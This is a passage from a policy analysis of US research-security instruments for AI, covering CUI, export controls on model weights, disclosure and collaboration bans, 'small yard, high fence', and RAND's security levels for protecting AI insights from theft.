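In 2024 JASON said that controlled unclassified information (CUI) rules might suit a few highly sensitive projects but still considered CUI "a rather blunt and ineffective tool". Accepting CUI ends a project's fundamental research status, which makes it hard to include foreign students, and some universities have said they will refuse such funding. Students on a controlled project also lose the chance to present their work and have outsiders criticise it. JASON added that the controls were unlikely to stop a determined rival of comparable strength. That argument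 is weaker than the others because it could be made against almost any protection, and the controls may still delay a rival by several months.

### The control on closed model weights

The Biden administration tried to control AI model weights directly through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created an export classification for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for firms from close allies. The threshold was about 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so no ordinary university project would have come near it.

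The rule didn't cover published weights. A company would have needed permission to send a model privately to a customer in Singapore, but not to post the same file publicly. Officials judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks, though this exemption seems self-defeating if the aim is to keep the model from China. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, which made sense because a rival could already download something better.

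The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally removed the classification in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted the renting of compute. No export control now applies specifically to closed weights, although general restrictions on embargoed countries and blacklisted companies can still apply. A company that wants to keep its weights out of China now has to rely mainly on its own security.

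### Disclosure rules

Disclosure rules affect many more academics. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 led federal agencies to ask grant applicants about their foreign positions, funding and other commitments on standard forms. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added required security training and barred members of malign foreign recruitment schemes from federally funded projects. NSF's *Policies and Procedures* now requires applicants to certify that they comply with both requirements, and their universities to file annual reports on foreign money.

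Donovan, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that this system protects the government's money but not the ideas. If NSF turns down the university group because of a member's ties to a foreign military, the group can still offer its idea to another funder. It may even conclude that the idea must be good, since the objection wasn't about merit.

Donovan cites the example of Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s over suspected communist sympathies. Qian went on to build China's missile and space programmes. The case is a good warning against driving talented people away, but deportation is much harsher than refusing a grant.

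Disclosure can help prevent some leaks, because some people have hidden obligations to pass results on, such as reports to a scholarship sponsor, and a truthful form reveals these before the work starts. JASON cited a co-authorship study that looked for undisclosed military connections and found 188 scholars in the United States affiliated with foreign military institutions. This shows that universities may not know about such ties, but not that any of the scholars passed on secrets.

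The rules can also encourage people to hide what they are meant to disclose. Some universities refuse students whose scholarships require them to return home, which gives applicants a reason not to mention the requirement. Several JASON members had heard of student networks advising people to leave artificial intelligence off their visa applications. Donovan is therefore right that disclosure doesn't protect an idea. It can reveal one way the idea might leave, if the researcher answers honestly or an investigator checks.

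### Bans on collaboration

Since 2025 Congress and the agencies have moved from asking about foreign ties to forbidding some of them. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list names foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. From fiscal 2026 the Pentagon may not spend money on fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution. AAU, an association of leading research universities, traces the funding bans to the defence acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026.

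In July 2026 the list grew to include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two prestigious civilian universities. It has more than 100 institutions from China, Russia and Iran, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. In August the department gave 30 leading American universities two weeks to review their ties with listed institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). By October universities were cutting ties to comply, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

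NSF plans to follow with a ban on using its money for joint work with institutions on US restricted lists or with their employees, which it announced in a letter of July 8, 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Senior researchers on a project also couldn't hold a post at a listed institution or take its funding during the award. NSF intends to start in fiscal 2027, together with new grant guidance that was still a draft in July. It used to decide case by case, as Quaggin (2026) notes in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

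In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broader rule that would ban using any federal grant to collaborate with "covered" foreign countries or entities, a group that includes foreign adversaries, according to Inside Government Contracts' *proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026). Congress has blocked the rule until December 11. AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, warns in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that some agencies are already writing parts of it into their own policies.

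These bans can stop partners in a joint project from sharing know-how and early results, but a researcher at Fudan can still read the university group's preprint on the day it appears. The bans also cut the American group off from what its partner knows, which is a real loss in a field where Chinese laboratories publish so much good work.

Separate rules cover personal data. Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports UCLA's October announcement that it would review some data before staff share it with certain countries, in line with Justice Department and NIH policies. The Justice Department's rule covers sensitive personal information in bulk, such as genomes and health records. It could affect a medical AI project but wouldn't normally apply to the university group's filtered web text.

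### Sanctions and AI conferences

Sanctions affect conferences mostly through the services organisers provide. American sanctions law has long exempted information and publications, so a US conference can generally publish a paper from Iran. But reviewing and editing are services, and publishers were unsure whether they could offer them until the Treasury relaxed its position in 2004.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it but doesn't forbid all contact with them. In May 2019, soon after Huawei was added to the list, the engineering society IEEE, which co-sponsors a leading computer vision conference, CVPR, barred the company's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within about a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Cautious organisers may restrict scientists more than the law requires, but neither their restrictions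 nor the legal ones stop anyone from reading a published paper.

### JASON's test for a single project

JASON recommended in 2024 that NSF judge individual projects instead of listing whole fields as sensitive. A heading like "AI" includes a great deal of harmless work, and a researcher can sometimes avoid a list by describing the same project as robotics. Under JASON's approach, the lead researcher would assess the project first and an NSF programme officer would check the answer. They would consider three things:

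- **Application.** What would people use the result for, and is it particularly suited to a military or intelligence purpose?
- **Maturity.** How close is the work to a usable technology? JASON uses technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven system in use).
- **Effect.** Would success have a significant, direct and predictable effect on national security?

Under JASON's proposal to NSF, most projects would need no protection. Sensitive ones would get measures such as extra training or better cybersecurity and remain fundamental research. Only highly sensitive projects would get formal controls, such as approval before publication, and lose that status. JASON also wanted NSF to consider whether protection would give the United States a meaningful advantage, which is most likely where the country has a clear lead.

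JASON's main reason for waiting is that early predictions about applications are often wrong. Research on invisibility cloaks had obvious military appeal but never produced a practical cloak. It did help engineers develop better antennas for 5G phones, which secrecy might have delayed.

The university group's project passes easily. It is meant to make training cheaper for almost any model and has no particular military purpose. The method works on small models in a laboratory, which puts it at about level 3 or 4. Its effect on national security is neither direct nor predictable, because someone would first have to show that the saving holds at scale and then train an important model. Researchers in many countries are working on the same problem, so secrecy would give the United States little advantage.

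The answer could change if the group used the same method to train a model that finds security flaws in power-grid software. The application would be specific, and an attacker could use the finished model the day it leaked. The group could still publish the training method while keeping the model and the flaws it had found private, but a list of fields would not capture that distinction.

JASON's approach fits AI less well on timing. JASON assumed that turning an idea into a practical technology takes heavy investment, and thought a review every three to five years was a good starting point. Software can go from a laboratory test to a product in weeks, so NSF would probably need to ask the three questions again with each annual progress report.

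The newer bans depend on the partner instead of the project. In its July letter, NSF concluded that reducing the risk wasn't enough when a listed institution was involved. It therefore treats a joint paper on the theory of neural networks the same as joint work on drone vision. This rule is much easier to enforce than JASON's test, but it doesn't help NSF identify dangerous projects that have no foreign partner.

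### What each instrument reaches

The law gives the university group little everyday protection. For example, no export list covers its record of 20 training runs, and no grant condition requires the group to guard it. Breaking into the server to steal the record is a crime, but a member who shares it may not be breaking any rule unless the group has made one.

| Instrument | Assets it can reach | Assets it misses |
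|---|---|---|
| Classification | Any unpublished part of a federally funded project, including the idea | Anything already public, and most privately funded work |
| Export controls, including deemed exports | Listed technology, source code and know-how that fall outside the two exclusions | Papers, published code and weights, ordinary training methods |
| CUI | Unpublished results, code and data, if the grant requires it | Everything in an ordinary open project |
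| Weights control of 2025 (withdrawn) | Closed weights of the very largest models | Published weights, smaller models and every other asset |
| Disclosure rules | Know-how and early results that someone has a hidden duty to pass on | The idea itself, and leaks by people with nothing to declare |
| Collaboration bans | Know-how and early results shared in federally funded joint projects | Papers, released weights and informal contacts |
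| Personal-data rules | Health, genetic and similar data | Ordinary web text, code, training recipes |
| Chip and cloud controls | Large amounts of compute abroad | Ideas, files and university clusters in the United States |

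## Which AI assets fit inside a "small yard, high fence"

US law protects little of the university group's unpublished work, and protecting all of it would be expensive and bad for research. A common proposal, which its supporters call "small yard, high fence", is to guard a few important technologies very well and leave everything else open. The yard contains those technologies, and the fence is whatever keeps rivals away from them.

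### From research policy to chip controls

Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two American policy researchers, applied the phrase "small yard, high fence" to China in a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Al Majalla republished as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. The first Trump administration was then considering limits on visas for Chinese science students and closer scrutiny of joint research. Laskai and Sacks thought such broad measures would do more harm than good. They wanted officials to decide which technologies mattered most to national security, work out where China was furthest behind and so most likely to steal, and aggressively protect only those technologies.

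The Standard's *Gates opening in China fence* credits Sacks with inventing the phrase, but the 2018 article itself credits Robert Gates, who had pushed for stricter export controls on fewer items when he was defence secretary.

JASON similarly called for high walls around narrowly defined areas of science in 2019. In Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (2020), Sacks asked whether the United States could stay open "in a way that's resilient", and Axios reported that JASON's answer was yes. JASON relied mainly on classification, and scientists can usually tell whether their work is classified. Export controls often depend on a technical threshold instead, which officials have to keep updating as the technology improves.

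Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made "small yard, high fence" a slogan for export policy in speeches in autumn 2022, when the administration was restricting chip sales to China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War export controls, describes his approach as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance. By the end of 2024 the controls had grown a great deal. *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that the administration was still using the metaphor to explain each expansion.

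Part of the trouble was that the phrase doesn't specify how far ahead the United States wants to be. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS told the United States Studies Centre's *Economic Security in a Turbulent World* conference that the original idea was to stay one or two generations ahead of China. Under that policy, old technology leaves the yard whenever something newer arrives. But Triolo notes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that Sullivan's speeches also called for as large a lead as possible. That aim gives a government no obvious reason to release any technology from the yard.

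The second Trump administration has shrunk the yard in some ways and enlarged it in others. In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six, and in 2026 the Commerce Department began considering some chip sales to China case by case. Over the same period, agencies banned more kinds of research collaboration. Analysts now use "small yard, high fence" mainly to judge how far policy has moved from the original idea.

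### Five tests for an asset

The strategy was designed for technologies, and a technology is too large a unit for deciding what to protect in an AI project. "Artificial intelligence" includes both a paper that anyone can read and a company's secret training recipe. The strategy works better for individual assets. An asset belongs in the yard only if all of these are true:

1. It matters to a rival.
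2. The rival can't easily get it, or something just as good, elsewhere.
3. Its owner can withhold it.
4. It stays valuable long enough for the protection to be useful.
5. Protecting it costs less than losing it would.

The fourth condition excludes a lot of academic work. A background check for a US security clearance often takes several months, so a university group that had to vet its members might publish before the checks finished.

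The fifth can be written as a rough formula. Protection is worthwhile if

chance of a leak × share of leaks it would stop × loss from a leak > cost of protection

On the earlier guesses, four months' early access to the group's method is worth about $1.25 million to a company with a large cluster. If the method has a one-in-ten chance of leaking before publication, and strict controls would stop half of such leaks, the controls are worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $1.25 million, or $62,500. JASON's lower estimate for the cost of handling controlled unclassified information was $1 million a year, or about $333,000 for four months. The loss from a leak would have to exceed about $6.7 million for the controls to be worth more than they cost.

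If the method had a military use, the country's loss could be much larger than a rival's gain. The university group, though, could stop some of the same leaks with less effort by restricting access to a shared folder, which takes a few minutes.

The table applies the five conditions to the group's assets. It also covers the equivalent assets at a leading AI company where the answer differs. "No" in the second-to-last column means that special controls aren't worthwhile, though the owner should still use passwords.

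| Asset | Matters to a rival? | Hard to get elsewhere? | Can be withheld? | Lasts long enough? | Worth the cost? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper and idea | Yes | No | No | No | No | Outside: anyone can read them |
| Idea before publication | Somewhat | Perhaps | For a few months | Rarely | No | Outside: the group will publish it anyway |
| University group's know-how | A little | No | Hardly | Yes | No | Outside: graduates take it with them, and other groups have similar skills |
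| Know-how from the largest training runs | Yes | Yes, but less than before | In part | Yes | Sometimes | Borderline: a company can limit who knows everything, but people change jobs |
| University group's code | A little | No | Yes | No | No | Outside: a good engineer or AI agent can rewrite it |
| Company software for running thousands of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside: it is large and hard to rebuild |
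| Filtered public text | A little | No | Yes | No | No | Outside: a rival can filter the same text |
| Company's private training tasks and answer-checkers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Inside: good checkers take a long time to build |
| University group's training recipe | A little | No | Yes | No | No | Outside: fully open models already come with one |
| Recipe for a leading closed model | Yes | Yes | With effort | For months | Yes | Inside: it could improve every model a rival trains |
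| Released weights | Yes | No | No | No | No | Outside: nobody can recall the copies |
| Unreleased weights of a leading model | Yes | Yes | Yes | For months | Yes | Inside: a thief with enough chips can use them at once |
| University compute account | No | No | Yes | No | No | Outside: a rival can rent the same hours |
| Very large clusters | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Inside: governments can count chips, despite smuggling |
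| University group's unpublished results | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | For months | No | Outside: a private folder is enough |

None of the university group's assets meets all five conditions. Its unpublished results come closest, since the record of 20 training runs could help a company decide whether to use the method in a large model. They fail only the cost condition, so another group's more valuable results might meet all five.

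The verdicts would also change if the group trained a model to find flaws in power-grid software or received secret code from a company partner. In either case, the project would contain something worth stealing that nobody intended to publish. Medical records also need protection to preserve patients' privacy, whether or not a foreign rival wants them.

### What a high fence costs

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives the most detailed account of what a high fence around AI ideas would involve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based it partly on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended while ten others contributed separately. The experts answered yes or no to whether attackers of different strengths could use each route of attack, and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers combined these answers into scores on a five-point scale. Comparing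 attackers' scores with defenders' showed where the draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

The 44 routes of attack fall into nine categories, including malicious software, stolen credentials, human intelligence, physical intrusion and compromised suppliers. The researchers took most of the routes from an earlier RAND study of model weights and added six for insights, mainly because people can give away an insight by talking about it.

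Each of the five levels is meant to stop attackers with certain resources.

| Level | Attackers | Time spent | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state behind them | A year | Up to $10 million |
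| 5 | 1,000 specialists with a state behind them | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and most organisations could adopt them quickly. From level 2 upwards, fewer people and machines have access to a whole insight. Level 3 adds formal rules for labelling sensitive information, a programme for detecting insider threats, separate networks and checks on suppliers. Staff would notice these measures, but a normal company could probably tolerate them.

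At levels 4 and 5, an organisation might need isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of this may be impossible without government help. Even with these measures, a level 5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, whereas the lower levels should "likely" stop the attackers they are meant for.

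The top levels would change research so much because researchers need to share ideas to work on them. A company can keep a weights file on a guarded server and let staff use the model without copying it, but it can't do the same with a training method that 30 people are trying to improve. They have to discuss what went wrong, and another team may already have solved the problem. If the rules keep the two teams apart, each may spend a month solving it.

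A university would have even more trouble, because doctoral students have to publish, present their work and defend a thesis. The university group in the example could reach level 2 without much disruption, and perhaps parts of level 3, but at level 4 it would operate more like a classified laboratory than a university department.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the security needed to keep a chosen insight from a chosen attacker, but leave it to the organisation to decide which insights to protect. A company could, for example, aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. The levels are a good guide to the kind of disruption to expect, but they don't include a price or an estimate of how many thefts each level would prevent.

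### The case for leaving academic AI open

Supporters of openness can argue that academic AI has almost nothing that needs protecting. Universities publish most of their results, and what they withhold is usually of little use to a rival or will soon be public. Each control therefore delays projects and drives away students with almost no benefit.

Wagner and Simon (2026) offer a similar test in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. They would sort research fields into green, yellow and red tiers, with green fields fully open. One sign that a field is green is that its results are already public or spread quickly around the world, so restriction brings no real advantage. Most academic AI research fits that description.

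AI might still end up in Wagner and Simon's red tier, which they base largely on existing government lists of critical technologies. The White House's 2024 list has 18 entries, and one is simply "artificial intelligence", the kind of broad heading that JASON advised against. Wagner and Simon themselves warn about relying on lists. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies largely out of date.

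Critics of full openness can reply that "almost nothing" allows for exceptions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving models after pretraining, including better ways to prompt them and connect them to tools. These techniques are cheap enough that a small team could use one to make a downloaded model more dangerous. Academic groups are good at finding them.

That is a good reason to check individual projects before publication, but a weak reason to control academic AI in general. The same techniques make models more useful in medicine and other fields, and several groups are often working on similar ones. A check would be most useful when a technique improves a specific dangerous ability and the group could leave that part out of its paper.

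### The case for guarding frontier methods now

Others argue that unpublished methods for training the most capable models need strong protection immediately, whether a company, university or start-up holds them. Their main reason is that a stolen method, unlike a stolen model, can improve every model a rival trains afterwards.

Stolen methods could also undermine chip controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. Better algorithms add another factor of three, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. Controlling chips protects only the first of these factors if the algorithms leak. The researchers cite DeepSeek as an example of better methods making up for weaker hardware. This supports the claim that methods are valuable, but it's poor evidence about theft because DeepSeek developed many of its methods itself.

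The argument for acting now is that a high fence takes years to build. An organisation that may eventually need level 4 or 5 has to plan secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks early. An organisation that waits until a method is clearly dangerous may have nowhere safe to keep it.

The obvious objection is that secrets in AI don't last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft or leakage could let an adversary make years of progress in much less time. That estimate seems too high for a single insight, since DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's preview. It is more believable for the theft of a company's entire collection of recipes, tools and failed experiments. Any one of those might soon be out of date, but rebuilding all of them would take much longer.

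Security also slows down the researchers it protects. If it makes a company's researchers 10 percent slower, the company loses about five weeks of progress a year, which would be worth it to keep a competitor three months further behind. A university group would lose the same five weeks and usually gain nothing.

The argument is therefore strong for leading companies and weak for most universities. It is also harder to apply to methods "wherever they are held", because important methods are hard to recognise before publication. A government that wanted to identify the next method as important as the transformer would have to review thousands of drafts a year, and the review system would be an excellent target for spies.

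### Fencing off a scientific peer

The 2018 article by Laskai and Sacks raised a different objection to broad restrictions. They noted that Chinese start-ups were strong in areas such as computer vision and machine translation, and expected American companies to need Chinese research and talent to keep up. As an example, they cited the American chip company Xilinx's purchase of DeePhi, a respected AI start-up in Beijing, which drew little notice in Silicon Valley.

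The objection is more persuasive now that more of the authors at a leading AI conference work in China than in the United States. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that blanket restrictions deprive American scientists of access to Chinese work and a clear view of what Chinese laboratories are doing. It reports that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors has fallen by about 20 percent in recent years, with the sharpest declines in sensitive areas of engineering.

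The fall in joint papers shows that collaboration has declined, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge either country lost. American researchers can still read Chinese papers and download Chinese models. They lose what they would have learned through personal contact, such as which results didn't hold up and which method a laboratory is about to abandon. The laser builders' experience suggests that such knowledge can matter a great deal. But a visit that taught American researchers these things could teach the Chinese side just as much.

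Figures for China's overall scientific strength are also an uncertain guide to its strength in AI. Wagner and Simon use the Nature Index, which counts papers in 145 leading journals, and note that Chinese institutions hold the top ten places in chemistry. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the index is a poor measure of their output. Wagner and Simon also acknowledge that about 57 percent of citations to Chinese papers come from within China, while 37 percent of citations to American papers come from within the United States.

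As a remedy, they propose that American scientists seek out partners in fields where another country leads, including China, and register sensitive projects so that universities and the government know about them. But one part of the brief reserves the yellow tier for close allies, while another encourages yellow-tier work with whoever leads the field. It is therefore unclear whether a Chinese AI laboratory would be excluded or preferred as a partner.

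Experts remain divided, and Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* collected their opposing views in November 2026. The White House budget office's proposed rule against using federal grants to work with China drew nearly half a million public comments. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the Washington Post analysed 50,000 of the comments and found about 88 percent negative.

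Those comments aren't a survey of scientists. People who dislike a rule are more likely to write in, and many of the commenters weren't scientists. The rule would also give political appointees more power over grants, so a negative comment may have nothing to do with China.

The costs of trade restrictions are better documented. Triolo cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study, which found that export controls imposed significant costs on the American companies making the restricted technology. The economists Liu, Liu and colleagues found that controls can speed up innovation in the country they target. Both results concern companies that lost customers or suppliers. A ban on joint research might work differently, because Chinese scientists could still read the American papers.

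Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* defends the chip controls and describes many of their critics as "industry-aligned analysts and consultants". Triolo, whom it names, works for a consultancy, and chip sellers have an interest in his conclusion. That is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't weaken the New York Fed's findings.

### Harmless pieces and sensitive wholes

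Officials sometimes want to withhold information that looks harmless because a rival could combine it with other information. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this "mosaic argument" in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985, when it let the CIA keep secret the names of researchers and universities involved in an old programme. President Obama's 2009 order on classification also allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed something the separate items didn't.

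For example, PaperRepro rebuilt methods by combining a paper with other groups' code, and outsiders have estimated the contents of training data by comparing two public files. A rival could also combine the university group's preprint with a student's talk, a job advertisement and the group's list of installed software. AI agents make this sort of search much easier. They can also cause the same problem inside an organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access could show staff information from projects they aren't cleared to see.

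Suppose the group leaves one setting out of its paper, and the setting has ten plausible values. A rival can find the right one in at most ten runs, or $1,000 at the group's cost of $100 per run. Two such settings have 100 combinations, which would cost up to $10,000 to test, and three have 1,000, which would cost up to $100,000. A sensible search would need fewer runs. For a large model, where one test might cost $1 million, even one missing setting could be a serious obstacle.

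Withholding a few pieces can work, mainly when experiments are expensive. It helps much less for small academic projects, where a rival can afford to try everything. Honest scientists also need the withheld settings to check the result, a drawback that the formula for leaks doesn't include.

Without limits, the mosaic argument can justify withholding any fact, because any fact might be the last one someone needs. For the argument to be useful, an official has to identify what a rival could piece together and show that the fact in question would make this much easier. Withholding the fact does little good if the rival lacks the other facts it needs or can get this one elsewhere.

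Protecting a collection often makes more sense than protecting its pieces. One line from the group's record of training runs is nearly worthless, but the full record shows how the method behaves as models get larger. The group can discuss single results freely and keep the full record in a private folder.

### Why yards grow

Rivals adapt to a fence, and officials then extend it. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips above a certain performance level. Nvidia designed versions just below the limit, so officials changed the limit in October 2023. Nvidia responded with the H20, which turned out to be well suited to running finished models, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for it too. Each change had a reason, but together the changes covered many more chips than the original rule. Fulcrum's *The Small Yard, High Fence Mirage* doubts that any government could keep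 such controls narrow.

Thresholds can also be out of date from the start. Triolo points out that the 2022 rules treated logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes as advanced, although leading manufacturers were already producing chips at 7 and 5 nanometres. The Diplomat (2024) described the overall result as a "large yard, low fence", with restrictions on many more technologies and a vaguer standard for including them.

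Research restrictions have grown as well. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) quotes a report that says NSF's July plan would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees. According to Global Times, the budget office's rule would in effect extend a 2011 ban from NASA to every federal agency. Public pressure has had some effect. AIBS reports that NSF removed from its draft grant guidance the provisions based only on the budget office's proposal.

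Officials have an incentive to enlarge the yard. An official who leaves a project unprotected may have to explain the decision to Congress if a secret leaks, but nobody has to explain a discovery that was missed because two scientists never met. Wagner and Simon similarly complain that policymakers dramatise the harm from engagement and ignore the harm from isolation.

Officials haven't measured those costs either. Triolo says the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 chip controls, and AIBS says the budget office admitted it couldn't quantify what its grants rule would cost. Without estimates, officials can't tell whether either policy meets the fifth condition, that protection should cost less than the loss it prevents.

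The Pentagon has shortened its list, so a yard can shrink, at least on paper. But the six remaining headings may still cover a great deal, since one of them is "applied artificial intelligence". Triolo wants a standing panel of technical advisers and regular updates to the thresholds. An expiry date might be simpler for research. Most AI insights lose their value within months or a few years, so a restriction could lapse after a year unless an official showed that the asset still met all five conditions.
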